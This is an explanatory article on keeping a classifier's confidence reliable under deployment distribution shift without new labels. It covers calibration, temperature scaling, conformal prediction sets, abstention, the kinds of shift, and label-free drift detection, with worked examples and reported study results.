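# Keeping a model's confidence reliable after deployment shift without new labels

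## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be right, and how does deployment break it?

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient record, to one of several classes. Most classifiers also output a number between 0 and 1 for the class they choose, which people tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. Confidence calibration is the study of when this reading holds and how to adjust the numbers when it does not. The adjustment normally needs labelled examples, which are inputs whose true class is known. This becomes difficult after deployment, when the model receives inputs that are unlike those examples and not yet labelled.

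*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes a medical imaging arrangement in which a physician reviews images with low-confidence predictions. If a prediction is confident but wrong, the physician, who might have caught the mistake, does not review the image.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if, of the predictions to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence,

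P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The probability on the left is taken over some distribution of cases, so calibration is a property of a model and a population together. A network can be well calibrated in one hospital and badly overconfident in the next, even though its weights haven't changed.

No finite sample can supply the exact probability for every value of p, so practitioners group predictions of similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

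ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

The table below illustrates this for an invented model that makes 200 predictions before deployment and 200 after, with the same distribution of confidence both times.

| Mean confidence in bin | Predictions | Correct, before | Gap, before | Correct, after | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 0.05 | 70 | 0.25 |
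| 0.75 | 60 | 45 | 0.00 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 18 | 0.10 | 14 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.045 before deployment and 0.24 after. The confidence column is identical in both periods, so nobody could detect the change from the model's confidence alone.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models that grade other models' work, notes that the usual fixed-bin ECE can be substantially biased and depends on the choice of bins. A model can also get a good ECE by ignoring its input and always reporting the overall success rate. The audit therefore relies first on the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened, and on the log loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the true answer. Most papers still report ECE. A difference of one percentage point between two papers means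 little, but shift usually produces much larger differences.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were more accurate than earlier ones but worse calibrated, and mostly overconfident. Temperature scaling was the simplest remedy they tried, and it worked best. A network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88 without scaling and 0.73 at T = 2. The practitioner chooses the T that makes the true labels in a held-out dataset most probable overall.

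Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number, T. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy don't change. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, a single value of T reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, the ECE of a 152-layer network fell from 5.48% to 1.86%. Nine years later, *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) still calls temperature scaling "the most widely used post-hoc fix", where post-hoc means that it doesn't change the trained network.

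Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, but their procedure doesn't check this. T is a constant that reflects how overconfident the network was on the held-out data, and it applies the same correction to every later input.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a prediction set, a group of candidate answers built to contain the true one with a stated probability. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the set contains the true answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the common "split" version.

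1. Divide the labelled data into two parts. Train the model on one part and keep the other, with n examples, for calibration.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a candidate answer fits an input. For a classifier it can be one minus the probability that the model gives to the candidate; for a model that predicts a quantity, it can be the distance between the candidate and the prediction. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples.
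3. Pick a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, put into the set every candidate whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the set for a new photograph contains every class that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. If there are no ties, the new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true answer is in the set. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be large.

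However, the guarantee is an average over inputs, so a method can reach 90% overall by covering nearly all the easy cases and far fewer of the hard ones. The guarantee also no longer holds when the new case comes from a different distribution from the calibration data. If inputs are harder in deployment, their scores tend to rank near the top, and q is too small because it was set using the old scores.

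### Abstention

Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or a fallback. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier paired with a selection function that outputs 1 for "answer" and 0 for "don't know". Usually the selection function compares the confidence with a threshold. A selective classifier is measured by its answer rate, which is the fraction of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers.

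In the invented table, a threshold of 0.9 before deployment gives an answer rate of 50% and a selective risk of 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises the answer rate to 80% and the selective risk to about 16%. After deployment, the model still answers half the cases at a threshold of 0.9, but 30% of those answers are now wrong.

"Coverage" has two meanings in the literature. In work on conformal prediction, it is the fraction of cases whose true answer lies in the prediction set. Geifman and El-Yaniv, and most later papers on abstention, use it for the fraction of cases the model answers. A model with "60% coverage" may therefore be failing badly, with prediction sets that miss the true answer in 40% of cases, or may simply be cautious and decline to answer 40% of them. Here coverage has the conformal meaning.

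Abstention works well under stable conditions. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a network with about 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image collection, and used roughly 5,000 labelled images to choose a threshold meant to hold the selective risk to 1%. On fresh images, the network answered 79% of the time and was wrong on 0.92% of those answers. The 1% limit holds with 99.9% probability, as long as the fresh images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

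Calibration lets a user read a confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being correct, but good abstention also requires confidence to rank correct predictions above mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that rescaling methods such as temperature scaling rarely change this ranking. If a model is most confident in its mistakes, shrinking all its confidences leaves those mistakes ranked highest, and a threshold will still reject correct predictions before it rejects them.

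### Covariate, label and concept shift

Call the distribution that supplied the labelled data the source, and the distribution met in deployment the target. Each is a joint distribution over inputs x and labels y, and probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

In the first factorisation, inputs occur with some distribution, and each input has some probability of having each label. In the second, classes occur with certain frequencies, and each class has its own distribution of inputs. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

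In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a phone app that recognises animals is trained on pictures taken in daylight, but in winter people use it at dusk. A given picture is as likely to show a cat as before, but dim pictures are more common. A model with the right probability for every input would stay calibrated, but calibration only requires confidence to match average accuracy at each confidence level. Suppose that half the pictures with confidence 0.8 are bright ones, on which the app is right 90% of the time, and half are dim ones, on which it is right 70% of the time. The errors cancel, so the app is calibrated at 0.8. If the share of dim pictures at that confidence rises to nine in ten, accuracy drops to 72%.

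In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, flu becomes more common between October and January, but its symptoms stay the same. If fever is four times as common in patients with flu as in other patients, then a rise in flu from 10% to 40% of patients raises the chance that a feverish patient has flu from 31% to 73%. A model calibrated in October will therefore underestimate the probability of flu in January.

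Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). For example, suppose a bank scores loan applicants on income and debts. After interest rates rise, applicants with the same income and debts default more often than before. Label shift also changes P(y | x), as the fever example shows, but the new class frequencies fully explain that change. The term "concept shift" is most useful for changes that class frequencies don't explain.

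Real shifts mix these kinds, and we cannot tell them apart from unlabelled inputs alone. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* points to separate corrections for covariate shift and label shift, each valid only under its own assumption, so the distinction still matters.

### How much reliability is lost

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large measurement of confidence under shift. They tested several methods of producing confidence on increasingly corrupted images, text and advertising data. For images, they used 16 types of corruption at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the median ECE was 0.049 with scaling and 0.127 without, but a quarter of the corrupted versions had an ECE of 0.18 or more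 even after scaling. On the advertising data, whose features they scrambled at random, scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

Newer models still have this problem. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that calibration error on CIFAR-100 rises with corruption severity for every method it compares. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncalibrated models built for ImageNet photographs reach an ECE above 55% on sketches of the same objects.

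Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, froze 16 pretrained image networks, trained a simple classifier on top of each for four satellite and aerial image collections, and simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severities. On clean images, the ECE was between 0.03 and 0.04. Under cloud, mean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34 at the third severity and 0.15 at the fifth, and almost every model became overconfident. Scaling with a temperature fitted on 400 clean labelled images did not help. Among the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the ECE at the third severity was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of images improved accuracy on clean data, but this gain shrank to zero as the cloud thickened.

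Some of these conditions are extreme. Full cloud hides the ground, so the image lacks the information needed to label it, and adjusting confidence cannot restore that information. Motion blur was much milder. Accuracy was still 0.66 at the third severity, and 13 of the 16 networks had an ECE below 0.2, though 0.2 is about five times the ECE on clean images.

Conformal guarantees are no more reliable under shift. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods that produce 95% prediction intervals, which are prediction sets for a numerical quantity, on seven engineering data sets under three conditions. In the first, test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. In the second, a soft shift, the target data are weighted toward one end of a physical variable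 such as temperature but still overlap the source data; on five of the data sets this is a pure covariate shift. In the third, a hard shift, the target data lie almost or entirely outside what the source data cover, as with concrete older than any specimen in the training data or an engine fault absent from the training data. The researchers tuned every method on source data only.

The table gives mean coverage for four of the methods. Conformalised quantile regression is a conformal method whose interval width varies with the input. A Gaussian process widens its intervals as inputs move away from the training data. A deep ensemble is a group of networks whose interval widens as their predictions diverge, and it has no conformal guarantee.

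| Method | Same distribution | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The soft-shift column looks tolerable, but the column beside it looks worse. On three of the data sets, the subgroups are bands of the shifting variable, so the worst subgroup shows how coverage falls with distance from the source. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always return an interval have average coverage between 0.40 and 0.75. The Gaussian process does best, partly because its intervals are so wide, spanning two thirds of the target's range on average. The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, can return no interval, and this is mostly what happened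 under hard shift.

One of the seven data sets follows a real air-quality sensor through its first winter. Lawal and colleagues trained on the hours before 1 December and tested on the months after it. On held-out hours from the earlier period, all four methods they tracked covered 93% to 97% of readings. From December to March, the Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% and conformalised quantile regression 86% to 93%. Validation on the autumn data had not revealed that coverage would fall. The fall is clear, but the study finds no systematic ranking of the methods under hard shift, and seven data sets, several of them from simulators, are too few to establish one.

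### The label-free setting

A team in this position has labelled source data, including any it used for calibration, and a fixed model that it can run but will not retrain. It also has unlabelled target inputs, which it can run the model on. A method that uses only these three things is label-free.

For the invented model in the first table, the team can therefore fill in each bin's confidence and number of predictions after deployment, but must infer how many of those predictions were correct. The inputs may provide further evidence, since dim photographs look different from bright ones even when the model's confidence does not change. Estimating the number of errors from this evidence requires an assumption about which part of the joint distribution has stayed the same.

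## What can unlabelled data reveal about errors, and what can it not?

Suppose a clinic uses a test for some disease. Among patients whose condition doctors already know, the test is positive for 80% of those who are ill (its sensitivity) and 10% of those who are healthy (its false-positive rate). The prevalence, or share of patients who are ill, is 10%. Out of 1,000 patients, 80 of the 100 who are ill test positive, as do 90 of the 900 who are healthy. That makes 170 positives, or 17% of patients, and a patient who tests positive has an 80 in 170 chance of being ill, or 47.1%. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* (Brownstein and Chen, 2021) reports the same figure for an antibody test with these properties.

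The test is a very simple classifier. It takes a positive or negative result as input and, for a positive one, gives a calibrated confidence of 0.47 that the patient is ill. The clinic then opens a branch in another town, where 38% of patients test positive and nobody yet knows which patients are ill. Whether 0.47 is still right depends on why the share of positives rose.

### Three explanations for the same data

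Under covariate shift, positive results become more common, but a patient with a given result is as likely to be ill as before. This could happen if doctors in the new town already run the same test and mostly refer patients who tested positive. The chance of illness is still 47% after a positive result and 2.4% after a negative one (20 of the original 830 negatives were ill). Of 1,000 new patients, about 179 of the 380 positives and 15 of the 620 negatives are therefore ill, so the prevalence is 19%.

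Under label shift, the disease has become more common, but the test still detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If the prevalence is π, the share of positives is 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), or 0.1 + 0.7π. The observed share is 0.38, so π = 0.28 ÷ 0.7 = 0.4. Of 1,000 patients, 400 are therefore ill and 320 of those test positive, so a patient who tests positive has a 320 in 380, or 84%, chance of being ill. Epidemiologists call this method of estimating prevalence the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It fails when the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, because the share of positives is then the same at every prevalence. EM prior correction, which repeatedly re-estimates the class frequencies from the classifier's outputs, gives the same 40%.

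The test may also have become worse. Perhaps a harmless infection in the new town triggers it in healthy people. If the prevalence is still 10% and the sensitivity still 80%, then 80 of the 380 people who test positive are ill and 300 are healthy. The false-positive rate is then 300 in 900, or one third, and someone who tests positive has only a 21% chance (80 in 380) of being ill.

| Explanation | Prevalence | False-positive rate | Chance of illness after a positive | Results that are correct |
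|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 19% | 25% | 47% | 78% |
| Label shift | 40% | 10% | 84% | 86% |
| Worse test, same prevalence | 10% | 33% | 21% | 68% |

The clinic observes 38% positives and 62% negatives in all three cases. Testing another 100,000 people would measure the 38% more precisely but would not help determine which case is true.

Intermediate explanations also fit. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* discusses a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which found that accuracy varied with prevalence. In the pooled data, specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each extra percentage point of prevalence. If the clinic's false-positive rate rises by half a point for each extra point of prevalence, the figures that fit are a prevalence of 30%, a false-positive rate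 of 20% and a 63% chance of illness after a positive test. In that case, label shift would be a reasonable guess, but it would overstate the chance of illness after a positive test by about 20 points.

The unlabelled results can still rule out some explanations. Under label shift, the share of patients who test positive must lie between 10%, if nobody is ill, and 80%, if everybody is. If 5% or 90% had tested positive, the clinic would know that something other than the prevalence had changed.

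A survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had a similar problem in April 2020. According to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), 50 of 3,330 volunteers tested positive, or 1.5%. In earlier trials on 371 samples without antibodies, the test had given three false positives. That rate would produce about 27 false positives among the volunteers. But three is too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1.5%, at which all 50 positives could be false. Recruiting more volunteers would not have resolved this. The team instead collected results for 2,953 more samples known to be negative, which are labelled data.

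### When unlabelled data determine accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, consider a team that knows the exact source distribution of inputs and labels and the exact target distribution of inputs, so small samples are not a problem. They prove that, even then, the team can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if the team's assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(y | x) in the target.

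If only one P(y | x) is possible, the team can combine it with the known inputs to compute the accuracy. If more than one is possible, there are some classifiers whose accuracy the team can't compute. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two candidates for P(y | x). A classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first candidate gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever it gives a lower one, is less accurate under the first candidate than under the second. The team has the same information whichever candidate is true, so no calculation from that information can give the right accuracy in both cases.

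The proof uses a classifier chosen so that its accuracy differs between the two candidates. A particular deployed model might have the same accuracy under both, but the team would need a reason to believe this about its own model.

Assuming either covariate shift or label shift leaves one candidate if a further condition holds. For covariate shift, every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source. For label shift, it is enough that no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. In the clinic's case, this condition is that the sensitivity and the false-positive rate differ.

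The team can then estimate the target error rate by reweighting errors in the labelled source data. Of the clinic's original patients, 9% were false positives and 2% were false negatives. Under covariate shift, each patient's weight is the new frequency of their test result divided by the old frequency, which is 0.38 ÷ 0.17 = 2.24 for positives and 0.62 ÷ 0.83 = 0.75 for negatives. The estimated error rate is 9% × 2.24 + 2% × 0.75, or about 22%. Under label shift, the weight is the same ratio for the patient's condition, which is 4 for ill patients and 0.67 for healthy ones. The estimate is then 9% × 0.67 + 2% × 4, or about 14%.

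An estimator that is correct under covariate shift is therefore wrong under label shift, and vice versa. Garg and colleagues conclude that no estimator, including the confidence-based one they propose, works for every shift.

Their example has two bell-shaped classes, and they state that the two error estimates differ for every classifier. This is too strong, because the proof contains a sign error. If the two classes are equally common in the source and the classifier's cut-off lies halfway between their means, both assumptions give the same error rate. The general result still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the estimates differ. The exception also shows that accuracy and confidence are separate problems, because the two assumptions still give different values of P(y | x), and so different correct confidences for individual inputs.

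### Weaker assumptions

A team might prefer an assumption that lets both the inputs and P(y | x) change. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) studies shifts in which the ratio of target to source probability for each pair (x, y) is proportional to exp(β·φ(x, y)). The analyst chooses the features φ. Features of the input alone give covariate shift, features of the label alone give label shift, and features that combine the two allow other changes in P(y | x). A program then estimates the coefficients β by looking for values that would turn the source input distribution into the target input distribution.

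This can go wrong in three ways. The true shift may not have the assumed form. Two sets of coefficients may imply the same target inputs, so that even unlimited unlabelled data cannot separate them. Or the two sets may imply slightly different inputs, but the sample is too small to show the difference. The clinic would have the second problem if it let both the prevalence and the false-positive rate vary, because it would have one equation and two unknowns. The program would probably still return an answer, because analysts often add a penalty on large coefficients, which picks one solution whether or not it is the true one.

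Choi used the fitted shift to adjust the model's predictions. In simulated regression problems where the assumed form of the shift was correct and the inputs were informative about it, the adjustment shortened the prediction sets by about 30% while coverage stayed near its target. When the inputs carried little information about the shift, the same adjustment could greatly reduce coverage. Choi leaves open how to decide from source labels and target inputs alone when the adjustment is safe.

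Unlabelled data help most when the team has a short list of explanations and the target inputs are inconsistent with all but one. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) gives an example in which a classifier could rely on either of two features, at least one of which works in both source and target. If only one feature classifies the source data well, the source labels are enough to choose between them. If both do, but the target inputs resemble source inputs on only one of them, the unlabelled target inputs are enough. If the target inputs resemble source inputs on both features, and the two features imply different labels, the team needs a small amount of labelled target data.

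### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

When the clinic's test got worse, the share of positives rose from 17% to 38%, which gave staff a reason to investigate. But P(y | x) can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. If the prevalence falls to 5% while the false-positive rate rises to 13.7%, then 40 ill and 130 healthy patients out of 1,000 test positive. The share of positives is still 17%, but the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill has fallen from 47% to 24%.

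If a shift changes how labels depend on inputs but leaves the distribution of inputs the same, no statistic of the inputs can detect it, because anything computed from the inputs also keeps the same distribution. This includes the model's confidence, its average confidence over a million cases, and the rate at which several fixed models disagree.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a bound that also covers small changes in the inputs. Consider a monitor that must decide, from the scores a fixed model gives to a batch of inputs, whether the batch comes from before or after a shift. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on the two kinds of batch, is at most

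½ (1 + δ),

where δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions of batches, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. If the inputs don't change, δ is 0 and the monitor does no better than a coin toss.

Sanderink tested this on CIFAR-10 images with a monitor that averages a model's error scores over 10,000 images. Sanderink measured the monitor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad batch above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.955 when the images were corrupted, but exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed.

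Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a similar check on 1.37 million consumer loans spanning 11 years. Four monitors tracked the loan features, the model's scores, its confidence, and the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how evenly they spread over the classes). The monitors moved clearly when the features changed, but in every time period none moved at all when only the labels changed.

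Both results were inevitable because neither researcher changed anything that the monitors use. The experiments don't show how often pure concept shift occurs. Many real causes of concept shift also affect the inputs. For example, a rise in interest rates changes who applies for a loan as well as who defaults. Researchers who study data streams call a change in the inputs virtual drift and a change in P(y | x) alone real drift. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a detector without labels can find virtual drift or a mixture of the two, but not real drift alone. Even when it finds a mixture, the team learns only that the inputs have changed, not what happened to the labels. Solozobov notes that those labels take 12 to 36 months to arrive in consumer credit.

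### Why label-free prediction sets can be needlessly large

A team that cannot tell which shift it faces could return prediction sets large enough to contain the true answer under every shift it considers possible. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) work out part of this tradeoff in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They require classwise coverage, which means that the sets contain the true answer in at least, say, 90% of each class's cases. Ordinary coverage is an average over all cases, so it can be 90% even if the sets nearly always miss a rare disease.

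A set that always lists every class meets this requirement without labels but is useless. Han and colleagues prove that, with no assumption about the shift, no label-free method can always meet it with sets of reasonable size.

Their argument compares two target distributions. For example, suppose a classifier of skin photographs should cover 90% of melanomas. A new camera took 20% of the target photographs, and the model gives melanoma a very low probability on all of them. Photographs of melanomas taken with the old camera make up 5% of all target photographs. Both distributions contain the same photographs, but none of the new camera's photographs shows a melanoma in the first, and all of them do in the second.

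1. A label-free method has the same information in both cases, so it returns the same sets. If it makes random choices, it makes them with the same probabilities.
2. In the second case, melanomas are 25% of all photographs, and 80% of them come from the new camera. The method may miss at most 10% of all melanomas. Even if every miss falls on the new camera, it can miss at most 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 12.5% of that camera's photographs. It must therefore list melanoma for at least 87.5% of them.
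3. In the first case, none of those photographs shows a melanoma, so the method could drop all these listings without losing coverage of any class. The sets are too large by at least 0.20 × 0.875 = 0.175 classes per photograph on average.

In general, the excess is at least m(θ − α) ÷ θ, where m is the share of inputs in the disputed region, θ is the share of the class's cases that fall there in the second distribution, and α is the tolerated miss rate. More unlabelled photographs don't lower this bound, because it holds even when the method is given their exact distribution.

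This is a worst-case result, and the two distributions are extreme. The proof allows any relation between inputs and labels in the target, however implausible given the source data. The result does not rule out label-free guarantees under assumptions that link source and target, such as covariate shift, label shift, or a known limit on how far the probabilities can move. It also does not mean that a label-free method will fail on a particular real shift.

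Han and colleagues also tested thresholds set for 90% coverage on source data under real and simulated shifts. They compared one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class. The two action-recognition rows below use recordings of human movement.

| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Mean set size, one → separate |
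|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, new people | 60 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Actions, new data set and sensor | 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 100 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Office objects, clip art to photographs | 65 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Varied objects, sketches to photographs | 345 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 4.9 → 13.9 |

The office objects have 98% coverage overall, but one class has only 19%. Separate thresholds correct most of this shortfall, but they don't help on the new sensor. On the sketches, they help the worst class but hurt others. Average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes falls from 0.87 to 0.78, and the sets nearly triple in size. A team could not have predicted these outcomes from the source thresholds alone. The failures are consistent with the theorem but don't prove it, and the experiments don't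 establish what kind of shift caused each failure.

In a simulation with pure label shift, separate source thresholds kept even the worst class at about 0.89, as theory predicts. Correcting for covariate shift instead, by weighting the source data according to how common each input had become, left the worst class between 0.80 and 0.87.

### The price in labels

A few labels can settle a question that no amount of unlabelled data can. If the clinic's doctors examine 20 randomly chosen patients with positive results, they should find that about 9 are ill under covariate shift, 17 under label shift, and 4 if the test has become worse.

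Classwise prediction sets need many more labels. Han and colleagues propose an audit that takes m labelled target examples from each class, sorts the nonconformity scores of the true answers, and uses one of the highest scores as that class's threshold. They choose which score to use so that, with high confidence, every class gets its promised coverage.

If m is too small, even the highest score is not safe. Each example has a probability of 1 − α of scoring below the correct threshold, so all m do with probability (1 − α)^m. With K classes and a permitted failure probability δ for the audit as a whole, Han and colleagues allow each class a failure probability of δ ÷ 2K. The factor of 2 reserves half of δ for a second guarantee, that the thresholds are not much too high. A finite threshold therefore requires

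m ≥ ln(δ ÷ 2K) ÷ ln(1 − α), rounded up.

For 10 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, this is ln(0.0025) ÷ ln(0.9) = 56.9, so the audit needs 57 labels per class, or 570 in total. If a class has fewer, its threshold is infinite and every prediction set includes it. The number of labels needed per class grows slowly with the number of classes, to 74 for 60 classes and 91 for 345. Ordinary split conformal prediction gives a finite threshold with only nine labels per class, but its 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples, so a particular sample may give a threshold that is too low.

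At 57 labels the threshold is the highest of the 57 scores, and the coverage it gives is 57 ÷ 58, or 98%, on average. That is safe but wasteful. To keep each class's coverage between 90% and 90% + η, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2K ÷ δ) ÷ η².

For 10 classes and η = 0.05, this gives 4,794 labels per class. The formula is convenient but loose. A direct binomial calculation gives roughly 900, which is still about 16 times the minimum. Halving η roughly quadruples the requirement under either calculation.

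Han and colleagues prove that this rate is unavoidable for any method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance. They construct pairs of target distributions whose correct thresholds differ by slightly more than the tolerance. Telling two such distributions apart takes a number of labels proportional to 1 ÷ η², and getting every class right at once adds a factor of log K. The proof does not cover methods that choose which cases to label as they go.

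With 79 labels per class on the 60 actions with new people, the audit's sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary classwise calibration on the same labels. With 149 labels per class, they were still 2.25 times as large. With 19 target labels per class, ordinary calibration covered the weakest tenth of classes less well than thresholds from the source data did, and it overtook them only at about 42 per class.

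These counts assume that the team can obtain labelled examples of each class on demand. Usually it labels cases as they arrive and must wait for the rare ones. If the rarest of 10 classes makes up 1% of cases, 12,800 labels are enough to give every class a finite threshold, compared with 570 when the team can choose the class of each example. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, Han and colleagues drew an average of 91 labels per class from a mixed stream, and 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

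## Can harmful shift be detected without labels?

Unlabelled inputs can show that the data have changed, but not necessarily whether the model has got worse, which is what an operator mainly wants to know. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) split photographs of 100 objects by viewing angle, using one half-turn as the source and the other as the target. Their test detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the old ones. Conversely, in the clinic example, a positive result can become half as reliable while the share of positives stays at 17%.

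### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. Such tests work poorly on raw images, which have thousands of pixel values, so Rabanser and colleagues first reduced each image to a few numbers. They compared several ways of doing this, and the best overall was to use the outputs of a classifier trained on the source data:

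1. Run the classifier on held-out source images and on target images, and record the probability it gives to each class. With ten classes, each image becomes ten numbers.
2. For each class, find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of these probabilities. If 30% of source images but 55% of target images have a "cat" probability below 0.1, the gap at 0.1 is 25 percentage points. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.
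3. Convert each gap to a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two distributions were the same.
4. Report a shift if the smallest of the ten p-values is below 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005. Dividing by ten, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of a false alarm across all ten tests to at most 5%.

Earlier work had justified this method for label shift, provided that different class frequencies always produce different frequencies of predicted classes, so that a change in the classes shows up in the outputs. For the clinic, this again requires the sensitivity and the false-positive rate to differ. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also detects many other shifts, but it misses any change in the inputs that leaves the distribution of outputs the same.

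They simulated shifts in MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images by adding noise, rotating and zooming, making adversarial changes, or removing images of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that the method detected.

| Target images | All shifts | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
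| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

With 100 images, the test usually catches a large shift but misses most small ones. A popular alternative, training a second classifier to tell source images from target images, did worse. It detected 21% of all shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000.

Large samples create a different problem because they let the test detect differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which most researchers treat as random draws from one distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a direct comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference did not harm the classifier. A tiny p-value is strong evidence of a difference, but it does not measure how much harm that difference does.

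### Controlling false alarms over time

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable if the operator runs it once. Suppose the operator instead runs it every day on fresh data and nothing changes. If the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Over a year, the operator should expect about 18 false alarms. A stricter daily threshold would help, but the operator would have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

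Conformal test martingales control the false-alarm rate over the whole deployment. For each new case, the monitor computes a nonconformity score, as in conformal prediction, and then a p-value, here the fraction of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. As long as the data remain exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If new cases become stranger than earlier ones, small p-values become more common.

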